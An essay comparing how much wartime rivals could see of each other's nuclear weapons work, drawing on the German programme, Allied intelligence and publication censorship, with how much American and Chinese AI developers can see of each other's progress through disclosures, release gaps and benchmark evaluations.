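# How much rivals could see of each other's progress in wartime nuclear physics and in frontier AI

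## What the Allies feared and what Germany was doing

The Manhattan Project, an American programme with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It cost about two billion dollars and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944. For most of the war its leaders believed they were racing Germany, where two chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. But Germany had no comparable programme. Its scientists spent the war on a small project to build a nuclear reactor, and the Allies were not confident of this until late 1944.

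American and Chinese companies now compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and each side again makes plans based on what it thinks the other is doing. They can see much more of each other's work than the wartime physicists could, though far from all of it. The wartime case is a useful starting point because historians can check what the Allies believed against the German records.

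### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin while bombarding uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. Lise Meitner, a colleague who had fled Nazi Germany that July, explained the result from Sweden. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can break into two lighter ones. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass becomes energy, far more per gram than a chemical explosive releases. Fission also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If every fission causes two others, eighty doublings are enough to split about 10^24 nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, this takes about a millionth of a second.

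Physicists describe such a chain reaction by its multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. At exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a reactor, and a bomb needs a value well above 1. A small lump of material loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain the reaction. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain it.

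Natural uranium will not explode because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope, or variety, that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. In the 1940s there were two ways to get material for a bomb. One was to separate the uranium-235 from the rest. The other was to run a reactor on natural uranium, so that some of the uranium-238 captured neutrons and turned into plutonium, another element that can be used in a bomb. Such a reactor needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more easily. The Americans used graphite and the Germans chose heavy water, a rare form of water with a heavier isotope of hydrogen.

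*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) gives American figures that show what each route required in practice. Separation is hard because the two uranium isotopes behave alike chemically and differ in mass by just over 1%, so a plant must repeat a slight enrichment many times. The complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion. By the end of the war it was using nearly 1% of all the electricity generated in the United States, and by mid-August 1945 it had produced about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb.

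Plutonium was cheaper. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram a day for each megawatt of power. The three 250-megawatt reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, together made about 560 grams a day, enough for a bomb (6.3 kilograms) every eleven days. Hanford still cost about $390 million, and its contractor hired over 94,000 people to keep an average workforce of 22,500. Workers then had to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel by remote control, behind thick concrete.

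A country that wanted a bomb had to build an enormous plant, however good its physicists were. An outsider who could establish that no such plant existed could therefore rule out a bomb.

### The two timelines

The table sets the German project beside Allied belief at the same dates.

| Date | In Germany | Among the Allies |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 1939 | The army convenes its first uranium conference | Albert Einstein signs a letter warning President Roosevelt of German research |
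| First half of 1942 | The army gives the project up; small-scale reactor research goes on | American scientists believe that they are well behind |
| December 1942 | Physicists are still at the stage of laboratory experiments | Vannevar Bush, head of American war research, reports that Germany may be six months to a year ahead |
| November 1944 | The last reactor experiment is in preparation at Haigerloch | The physicist Samuel Goudsmit concludes that Germany has no bomb |
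| April 1945 | The Haigerloch reactor fails to sustain a chain reaction | American forces reach the site and seize its scientists |

Germany started early. In April 1939, four months after the discovery of fission, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the Army Ordnance Office, which developed new weapons, about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. The office held its first uranium conference on 16 September, two weeks into the war. It assigned Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theoretical physicist, to work out how a reactor would behave. At a second meeting in October, somebody asked him about weapons. According to Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945*, he answered that the physics allowed a bomb but that technical and economic problems ruled one out for the next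 few years.

His written report followed that winter and dealt with reactors. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, went through its equations and found no derivation that concerned a bomb, although Heisenberg did state that an explosive would need almost pure uranium-235. The Germans treated plutonium similarly. Their physicists learned from an American journal article in June 1940 that a reactor would breed a suitable new element. The army's review of February 1942 praises the idea in its introduction and conclusion, but Popp and colleagues conclude from its technical chapters, which draw on 140 secret reports, that nobody had done any work on it.

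In 1942 the German authorities decided not to turn this research into an industrial programme, though accounts differ on how that happened. According to *Selling Uranium* (Walker 2024), an evaluation made clear that Germany could not build atomic bombs in time to influence the war, and the army then passed the project to the civilian Reich Research Council. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, puts the turning point in June, when the scientists judged isotope separation too difficult for wartime and shifted to reactors for powering ships. Popp and colleagues doubt there was ever a bomb proposal to reject, since no one had asked the scientists to write one.

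German and American laboratory work was level in mid-1942. In early summer, Heisenberg and Robert Döpel in Leipzig got more neutrons out of a reactor experiment than they had put in, a few weeks before Enrico Fermi did the same in Chicago. The Leipzig apparatus held 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water. By December, when Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, he had over 350 tonnes of graphite and about 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research over the whole war.

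The project ended in a former beer cellar in Haigerloch, a small town in the south-west, where the scientists had moved to escape the bombing of Berlin. There they hung 664 cubes of uranium on wires in a tank of heavy water. Their measurements implied a *k* of 0.85. A modern computer simulation by Wiesenmüller and colleagues gives 0.952, which means that every hundred neutrons led to about 95 more on average, so the reaction died away. They calculate that a somewhat wider tank could have sustained the reaction with the uranium on hand, but only with nearly two and a half times as much heavy water as the group had.

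Historians still argue about whether the German scientists tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker thinks the answer depends on what "tried" means, since they made no industrial effort but worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues sharply dispute that they worked that hard and say that the programme "was never started", citing the absence of any serious German bomb theory. But Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, notes that Army Ordnance in 1942 put the uranium-235 needed for a bomb at 10 to 100 kilograms, which is about right. Somebody in Germany therefore understood more than the lack of a serious theory might suggest. For a rival looking in from outside, the point that matters is still that Germany never built the plants.

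Popp and colleagues think a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, but that a few plutonium bombs were just conceivable if a determined project had begun by about mid-1940. This counterfactual is based on American costs and schedules and assumes that Germany was lucky throughout, so it is weak evidence. It does suggest that the Allies' early fear was not foolish.

### What the Allies believed

Alarm about a German bomb began before the war. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked in Berlin before moving to the United States, drafted the letter that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. In it they told Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and closed with a warning about German research. The government did little at first. Its first grant for fission research was $6,000, and by November 1941 it had spent about $300,000 in all. Work sped up after the United States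 entered the war that December, and by the summer of 1942 the scientists, several of whom had trained in Germany and revered its physics, were close to panic about how far behind they might be. In Britain, however, the physicist Rudolf Peierls had been reading the German journals and found them, on the whole, reassuring.

The *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) is the best single record of what Washington knew. Vannevar Bush signed it on 15 December for the committee in charge of the project, and it went to the vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. Bush asked them to approve a programme of about $400 million, of which the project had only $85 million in hand, to build a uranium separation plant of 4,600 units, full-scale plutonium reactors, a smaller electromagnetic separation plant and heavy water works. He saw a good chance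 of having bombs by the first half of 1945.

Bush's page on Germany contains two facts. The Germans had started work in 1939, and after occupying Norway they had raised the output of a heavy water plant there and shipped the heavy water to Germany. Bush inferred the rest. Judging by the American timetable and its difficulties, he thought it highly improbable that Germany could use a bomb in 1943, but given the German head start, he thought it entirely possible that the Germans were "six months or a year ahead". He added that "almost no real information is available" and called such comparisons nearly pure speculation.

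Germany's head start was weak evidence that it was ahead. An earlier start puts a rival ahead only if it keeps working at roughly the same pace, and Bush had no evidence about Germany's pace. The German army had left the project months before he wrote. His report does contain a hint against a German lead. In a passage on ore supplies, Bush mentions that a study of the uranium sources under German control in south-east Europe had found no unusual activity at the principal mines. He used this finding to discuss whether the Allies could control the material, and drew no conclusion from it about German effort.

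Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December. Fear of Germany was one reason, but Bush also argued that atomic power would have great value after the war and that the United States had to be among the nations that possessed it. Still, fear made the work urgent, and *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the bomb, describes the project at the start of 1943 as having "a sense of urgency driven by fear".

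The Allies took almost two more years to correct their view of German progress. In the autumn of 1943 the army set up the Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the advancing armies to find out what German physicists had done. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that by November 1944 Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one in any reasonable time. The capture of the laboratories and most of the leading scientists finally confirmed this in the spring of 1945, when the American plants were already running.

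### Intention, effort and achievement

Observability is how much an outsider can tell about a rival's intentions, the scale of its effort, and how far it has got. The German case shows why it is a mistake to combine the three and call a country simply open or closed.

German *interest* in nuclear energy was public. In the summer of 1939 the physicist Siegfried Flügge discussed its uses in a scientific journal and then in the Berlin daily *Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*. But the Allies could not see whether Germany intended to build a bomb. Its interest in heavy water did not settle the question, because heavy water suited a reactor for power as well as one for plutonium, a point made in Bush's report. German *effort* was visible only in Norway, and the Allies could not measure the total. They most needed to know that Germany had no equivalent of Oak Ridge, but that was hard to establish from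 abroad. As for *achievement*, an observer who saw everything in the Leipzig laboratory in June 1942, and nothing else, would have judged the two sides even.

The Germans also knew little of the Allies' progress. Popp and colleagues note that German intelligence apparently did not know about the huge workforces at the American plants. The captured German physicists were astonished when they heard about Hiroshima. Wellerstein points out that the Germans also lacked one of the Allies' motives, since they never feared an Allied bomb as the Allies feared a German one. In his view, the American decision to go ahead is the one that needs explaining, because the Germans judged the gamble not worth the expense and the Americans only just finished in time.

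### Today's rivals

The competitors in AI are mostly companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and several younger firms in China. They compete to build frontier models, which are AI models among the most capable at a given time. Their governments fund, supply or restrict them to varying degrees, but neither country has a single project like the Manhattan Project.

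To make a frontier AI model, a developer starts with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The developer runs the network over large amounts of text, code and images, often for months, on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute. The developer then trains the model further on tasks such as mathematics or programming, rewarding good answers. Some developers also use distillation, which means training on the outputs of another model, sometimes one belonging to a rival who has not agreed to it. Next, the developer tests the model for dangerous behaviour and runs it on benchmarks, which are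 fixed sets of tasks used to compare models.

After that, it can sell access to the model and keep the parameters on its own servers, as the leading American companies do with their best models. It can instead publish the parameters so that anyone can download, run and test the model. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and Chinese developers have released many of the strongest. Or it can release nothing and use the model in-house, as an internal model.

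Each of these steps can leave traces. A data centre takes up land and draws power, and competitors can test a released model. Outsiders can also measure the release gap, which is the number of months between one side's release of a capability and the other side's release of an equal one. Bush had no such figure for Germany. But outsiders can judge only part of a company's achievement from its released models, because the company chooses what to sell. Released models are weaker evidence of effort, and very weak evidence of what a company or a government means to do next.

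The question is whether American and Chinese AI developers can see enough of each other's progress to avoid the mistake of the 1940s, when the Allies raced at full speed against Germany, which had never properly entered the race. They would also need to see enough to avoid underestimating each other, as American intelligence underestimated the Soviet Union after the war. It put the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb at 1953 but, as Houghton recounts, found out in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had already exploded one.

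## Published research and what silence means

For about a year after the discovery of fission, anyone with a good physics library could follow the work of the leading laboratories. Readers could learn from a paper what a laboratory had found and, roughly, what its priorities were. By the end of 1940 most of this evidence had disappeared, and foreign readers had to decide what its absence meant. AI developers also disclose less than they used to, but largely for commercial reasons, which makes their silence harder to interpret.

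### From open publication to censorship

In early 1939 nobody knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Only Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris and Fermi and Szilard's at Columbia University in New York were doing the difficult experiment that could settle the question. Both had detected the neutrons by mid-March, and the French published first, in *Nature*. In a second paper, printed on 22 April, they estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

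Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reports that after the French paper came out, the physicist George Thomson, in Britain, decided to warn his government and started experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Harteck and his assistant independently sent the army the letter that started its interest. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) adds that German scientists held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, a week after the paper came out. The news may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. The paper was excellent evidence of what the French knew, and it also gave scientists in at least two other countries a reason to go to their governments.

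Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and persuaded the British government to keep his patent on it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. His colleagues disliked the idea and suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent. On 2 February 1939 he tried again in a letter to Joliot in Paris, which survives in their correspondence. The letter was oddly tentative. Szilard explained that he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable he might have to send later, though he did mention bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, describing his own work on fission but not mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable from Szilard, and the French published their results.

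The cable finally went out on 31 March, signed by Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf, and proposed a workable scheme. Authors would still submit papers to the journals to record who had been first, but the journals would delay printing, and the laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong in principle but had agreed to go along with the majority, and two leading British physicists promptly supported the scheme. Joliot answered on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported a similar discovery in Washington. This was a misunderstanding, as the Washington group had found a few stray neutrons that appear seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this, but Joliot cabled back that he thought it best to publish. In a letter later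 that month he accepted the principle of an agreement but said it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject.

The French had other reasons, according to Weart. They doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and they needed to be first if they wanted money to develop nuclear power. Szilard thought the Americans should withhold their results even if the French published, because they would know Joliot's results while he did not know theirs, and he would have to agree to secrecy. Szilard's colleagues at Columbia were not persuaded and released their papers.

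When war broke out in September, scientists in France, Britain and Germany began to withhold their fission results, while Americans went on publishing. As late as April 1940, Szilard could get no more from the American government's uranium committee than an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised this self-censorship in June without the government's involvement. He had become chairman of a subcommittee of the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and held back the rest, promising that they would eventually be published under their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled everything that American journals printed on fission.

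### Element 93 and graphite

Breit's committee was slightly too late to stop one important paper. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton worked out that uranium-238 in a reactor should turn into a new element (plutonium) that would itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to hold his article back. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made element 93 (neptunium) by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Neptunium decays into plutonium, so they had published the first step of Turner's process without noticing the connection with fission. Others noticed it and protested, some from as far away as Britain.

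Ord argues that the countries that would have gained most from this paper did not notice it at the time. This is true of the Soviet Union, whose physicists found the article three years later, after spies in America had alerted them to plutonium. It does not seem true of Germany. German physicists read the article that summer, and Ord himself dates their idea of a plutonium bomb to July 1940. He reports that by May 1941 they had isolated neptunium and looked for plutonium, but their neutron source was too weak to make enough to detect. Popp and colleagues credit them with somewhat less work. On either account, the Germans had read about the cheaper route to a bomb in an American journal and did very little with it, so an outsider who knew which papers they had read would still have misjudged their effort.

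The Americans did withhold their result on graphite. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will absorb a passing neutron as a cross-section, the effective size of the target the nucleus presents. A neutron collides with many carbon nuclei before it slows enough, so graphite is usable as a moderator only if carbon's absorption cross-section is tiny. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured it and found that it was. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia who had decided against secrecy the year before, changed his mind and asked Fermi to keep quiet.

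Later that year Walther Bothe and a colleague made the same measurement in Germany and got it wrong, perhaps because their graphite was impure. They reported in January 1941 that carbon absorbed a substantial number of neutrons. The Germans gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks the course of the war might conceivably have been different if Fermi's figure had been published.

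Publishing Fermi's graphite measurement would have corrected a serious German mistake, but it probably would not have produced a German bomb. According to Ord, Soviet physicists also measured graphite correctly and published their result in the *Physical Review* in 1940. The Germans had read about element 93 in the same journal, so they either missed the Soviet result or did not believe it. They would have taken a result from Fermi more seriously. But a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, compared with one or two for a heavy-water reactor, as well as a great deal of unusually pure graphite, and Germany had not committed itself to industrial work of any kind.

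The Allies did not know that a bad measurement was part of the reason Germany wanted Norwegian heavy water. They saw only the demand, which looked like a sign of progress.

### What Flerov inferred from missing papers

Anyone who followed the journals closely could see the American censorship. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start one too. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940 and adds that the names of prominent physicists and chemists were also disappearing from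 the journals.

How much a silence like this reveals depends on how likely it would be without a secret project. In the notation of probability theory,

odds after the silence = odds before × P(silence | project) / P(silence | no project).

Suppose Flerov had put the odds of an American project at one to four, or 20%, and thought silence ten times as likely with a project as without one. Silence would then have raised his odds to ten to four, or about 71%. These numbers are illustrative, but a high ratio is reasonable for 1940, because fission was the most exciting subject in physics and a whole country's physicists would hardly have dropped it at once for no reason.

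By 1942, a gap in published research could also mean that physicists had moved to other war work. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear research in 1941 largely for this reason. An American who noticed the gap in Soviet journals and inferred a secret bomb project, as Flerov did from the gap in American ones, would have been wrong. This explanation was less likely for the American gap because, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, atomic papers disappeared at the end of 1940, a year before the United States entered the war.

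Even then, the silence was weak evidence of the scale of the American work. Breit's committee cleared fission papers from the journals in the summer of 1940, when the government was still spending very little on fission. Anyone who inferred a huge industrial project from the missing papers in early 1941 would have been more than a year too early. The physicists had stopped publishing because they feared Germany, before their government had decided anything. Flerov happened to write just before the American effort grew enormously.

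It is unclear whether Flerov's letter made much difference. On 28 September 1942 the Soviet State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible. By then the government had reports from its spies, which were much more detailed than anything Flerov could have worked out from a library. Kovalchuk and colleagues note that the laboratory the government set up in 1943 still had only about 100 people a year later, including support staff.

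Soviet readers later learned more from a smaller omission. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, partly to establish what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut down a reactor, but officials cut it from the second. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and realised from the cut that the problem was important. Because they had both versions, the omission could mean little else.

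### German openness taken for deception

American scientists tried to learn about Germany in the same way. In late 1942 some of them suggested sending colleagues to neutral Switzerland to collect German and French periodicals. Houghton relates that the following year physicists advised Major Robert Furman, who ran the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence, to follow German journals in electronics and chemical engineering as well as atomic physics, because a bomb programme would need all three. They also told him to look for connections between scientists, engineers and industry. This was good advice, because Germany already had good physicists, and new links to industry would have been a better sign that it was trying to build something.

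The journals that smugglers brought out through neutral countries contained articles by prominent German scientists on atomic physics and isotope separation. American censors would have stopped such articles. The simplest explanation was that Germany did not consider the subject very important, but the American analysts decided that the Nazi government had let the articles through to make the Allies think it had given up. The analysts had also heard a great deal about German rockets and almost nothing about uranium, which they took as a sign of exceptional secrecy. But the Germans had to test their rockets in the open, so informants had much more to report about them than about a small laboratory project.

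The analysts thus took a lack of information as evidence of a German bomb programme and refused to count published information as evidence against one. This is a mistake in logic as well as in judgement. Write *H* for the belief that Germany has a serious programme and *E* for the appearance of open articles on isotope separation. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

Before anyone opens the journals, the probability of *H* is an average of its value if the articles are there and its value if they are not, weighted by how likely each case is. So if finding no articles would raise the probability, finding them must lower it. An analyst who thought Germany might well plant articles could fairly lower it only slightly. But real results on isotope separation would have helped the Allies, which gave Germany a reason not to use them as bait. The analysts were also judging German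 publications by American censorship rules, a form of mirror-imaging. Peierls, who had found the German journals reassuring, came closer to the truth.

He did not have the full picture either, because German scientists were writing secret reports for the army throughout. An open article on one subject therefore did not show that they had nothing to hide on another. In 1942 they even published their own paper on neptunium in *Die Naturwissenschaften*, a leading scientific journal. This suggests that whoever approved it saw no great military value in the route to plutonium. The publication was real evidence against a large German programme, though far from proof.

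### What AI developers disclose

AI developers usually publish a description of a new model when they release it, often in a technical report. A rival would most like to know the model's architecture (how the network is arranged and how many parameters it has), its training data, its training compute and the methods that improved it after the first stage of training. Companies differ widely in how much of this they reveal.

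When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, and a long list of test scores. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that the company promised to release the parameters and a research paper in the following weeks. This order is convenient for a company because customers and journalists see the scores before competitors see the methods. Training compute can't be calculated from the model's size alone, because it also depends on the amount of training data and how many of the parameters the model uses at a time.

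Moonshot also described experiments in which the model did work useful for building AI. In one, it wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for AI chips, and on some tasks this ran faster than a widely used one. In another, it designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run. Clark points out that the company did not say whether it had used any of this in its own work. A rival would want to know, because a tool that is already speeding up development of the next model matters much more than an impressive demonstration.

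The broadest survey of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, each with a definition and an example of a sufficient disclosure. Twenty concern training data, nine concern compute, and others cover the model itself and what happens after release, such as usage policies. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven reported on themselves, and the researchers collected information on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with some help from AI agents. Companies could respond and clarify their practices.

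| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information gathered by the index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports, same indicators |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven company reports, six compiled by the team; new indicators |

Wan and colleagues interpret the last row as a decline in transparency. The averages alone are weak evidence of this, because the team raised the standard for several indicators in 2025 and added companies it had not scored before. Much of the earlier rise also came from companies filling in the team's forms. Direct reversals are stronger evidence. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its model's training compute (6 × 10^23 operations) in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest. Companies have also become less willing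 to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of those contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024 and only 30% in 2025.

The companies reveal least about the data and computing power used in training, and about how people use their models after release. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which let anyone download their models, predictably did better on this, but their overall scores were only 32 and 26. The published parameters show how a network is built, but not what data went into it, how many failed attempts came before it or how much computing power the company used.

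American companies scored slightly higher than foreign ones on average, mostly because they disclosed more about usage and accountability. Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also scored higher than those that had not, for the same reason. The higher American scores therefore don't mean that a Chinese competitor can learn more from American reports than American companies can learn from Chinese ones. Regulators and customers can make companies more transparent without giving rivals much of the information they want.

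### Whether silence still means anything

AI companies have many reasons other than a breakthrough to keep quiet. A company that publishes a useful training method gives it to its competitors, and one that reads competitors' papers while publishing little has the advantage Szilard described in 1939. A developer that lists its training data may also help copyright holders sue it, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The habit dates back to at least 2023, when Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* noted that OpenAI had openly said it would not be transparent.

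This greatly weakens inferences like Flerov's. If a company with an important secret would withhold its methods nine times in ten, and a company without one would do so eight times in ten, then silence raises a 20% suspicion to only about 22%. These figures are again invented, but the index suggests that the real rates are also close. Disclosure seems to depend more on a company's business than on its technical position. The four companies that mainly sell to other businesses scored on average about five times as many points on data, compute and other inputs as the rest. IBM, which is not among the leading developers of the most capable models, scored 95. xAI, which is trying to build frontier models, tied for last place at 14 with Midjourney, which is best known for generating images. Five large developers that belong to the same industry body, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all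 scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad score but see little to gain from a very good one.

A change in a company's own behaviour should be more informative, though it can also mislead. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 in a year. Meta had been reorganising and the index had changed its criteria, so the fall need not mean that Meta was hiding a breakthrough. New government limits on technology transfer could also silence many laboratories at once without any change in their work.

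A narrower gap in a company's publications would be better evidence that it was hiding something. Suppose a company kept publishing about most of its research but stopped publishing about one promising method, and the people who had worked on that method stopped publishing altogether. General commercial caution would not explain the change, because the company was just as cautious before. Soviet readers noticed something similar when American physicists' names disappeared from the journals, and it would be a good reason to look further. But the people might have changed jobs, or the method might have failed. Even if a rival guessed correctly that the company was hiding something, the rival still would not know how large the project was or whether it was working.

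## Released models and benchmark tests

Flerov had to reason from missing papers because he had no American bomb to examine. A finished product is much better evidence. According to Houghton, intelligence analysts who can see an aircraft can calculate its speed and payload, but those working on scientific intelligence have to estimate what a country's scientists might manage later.

German rockets were more like the aircraft, since informants could watch the test flights. In June 1944 a test rocket went astray and crashed in neutral Sweden, and British engineers obtained the wreckage. It misled them for a while because it carried radio equipment intended for another missile, and they assumed the rocket was normally steered by radio. The uranium project's reactor never worked, so the Allies had no product to examine.

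AI developers sell working products, and a rival can buy access like anyone else. A rival can also copy an open-weight model for free and test it thousands of times, which the British could not do with the rocket. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, downloaded a Chinese model and ran it on its own servers, so the developer, Z.ai, could not see the questions or change the model during testing.

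### Matching a model to an earlier rival

To measure a release gap, an evaluator gives the same tests to models from both sides, finds the earlier rival model that scores about as well as the new one, and counts the months between their releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured the gap in hacking ability in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

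One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight need an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

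The other part used simulated computer networks. In one, called The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a company's network and has to work through a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

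DeepSeek V4-Pro does not quite fit that range. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. So DeepSeek was more than seven months behind on this test. AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has only a few networks.

A release gap also measures only how long it took to match past models. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February 2026. All the models it matched came out before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI points out that GLM-5.2's gap does not predict how long the next open-weight models will take to match those April releases.

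The research group Epoch AI has published figures that show how much this can matter. It combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by eight points. For example, Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. But the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate eight points take

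8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

Four months ago, the leaders were at the followers' current level. At the leaders' average pace, the followers would need seven months to cover the remaining distance. The two figures match only when progress is steady. If the leaders suddenly improve, the distance grows at once, but the four-month figure grows only as time passes.

### A scale for ability

Matching works well if one older model does about as well as the new one on everything. Usually it does better on some tests and worse on others, so CAISI puts all models on one scale. It borrows item response theory from the design of school examinations. A statistician who knows which students answered which questions can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. On its published scale, a model of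 ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400)).

An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are one to one. A model 400 points lower has odds of one to ten and solves the task about 9% of the time. If the better model solves a task 90% of the time, the weaker one solves it about 47% of the time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in probability, which is impossible for a model that already succeeds half the time.

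CAISI used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results in May. The tests covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. According to the formula, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed in about 7% of attempts at a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. CAISI judged it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

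On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, however, its model was roughly level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of them use tasks that are not public. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so it probably ran the model properly. Most of the difference between two months and eight seems to come from the choice of tests.

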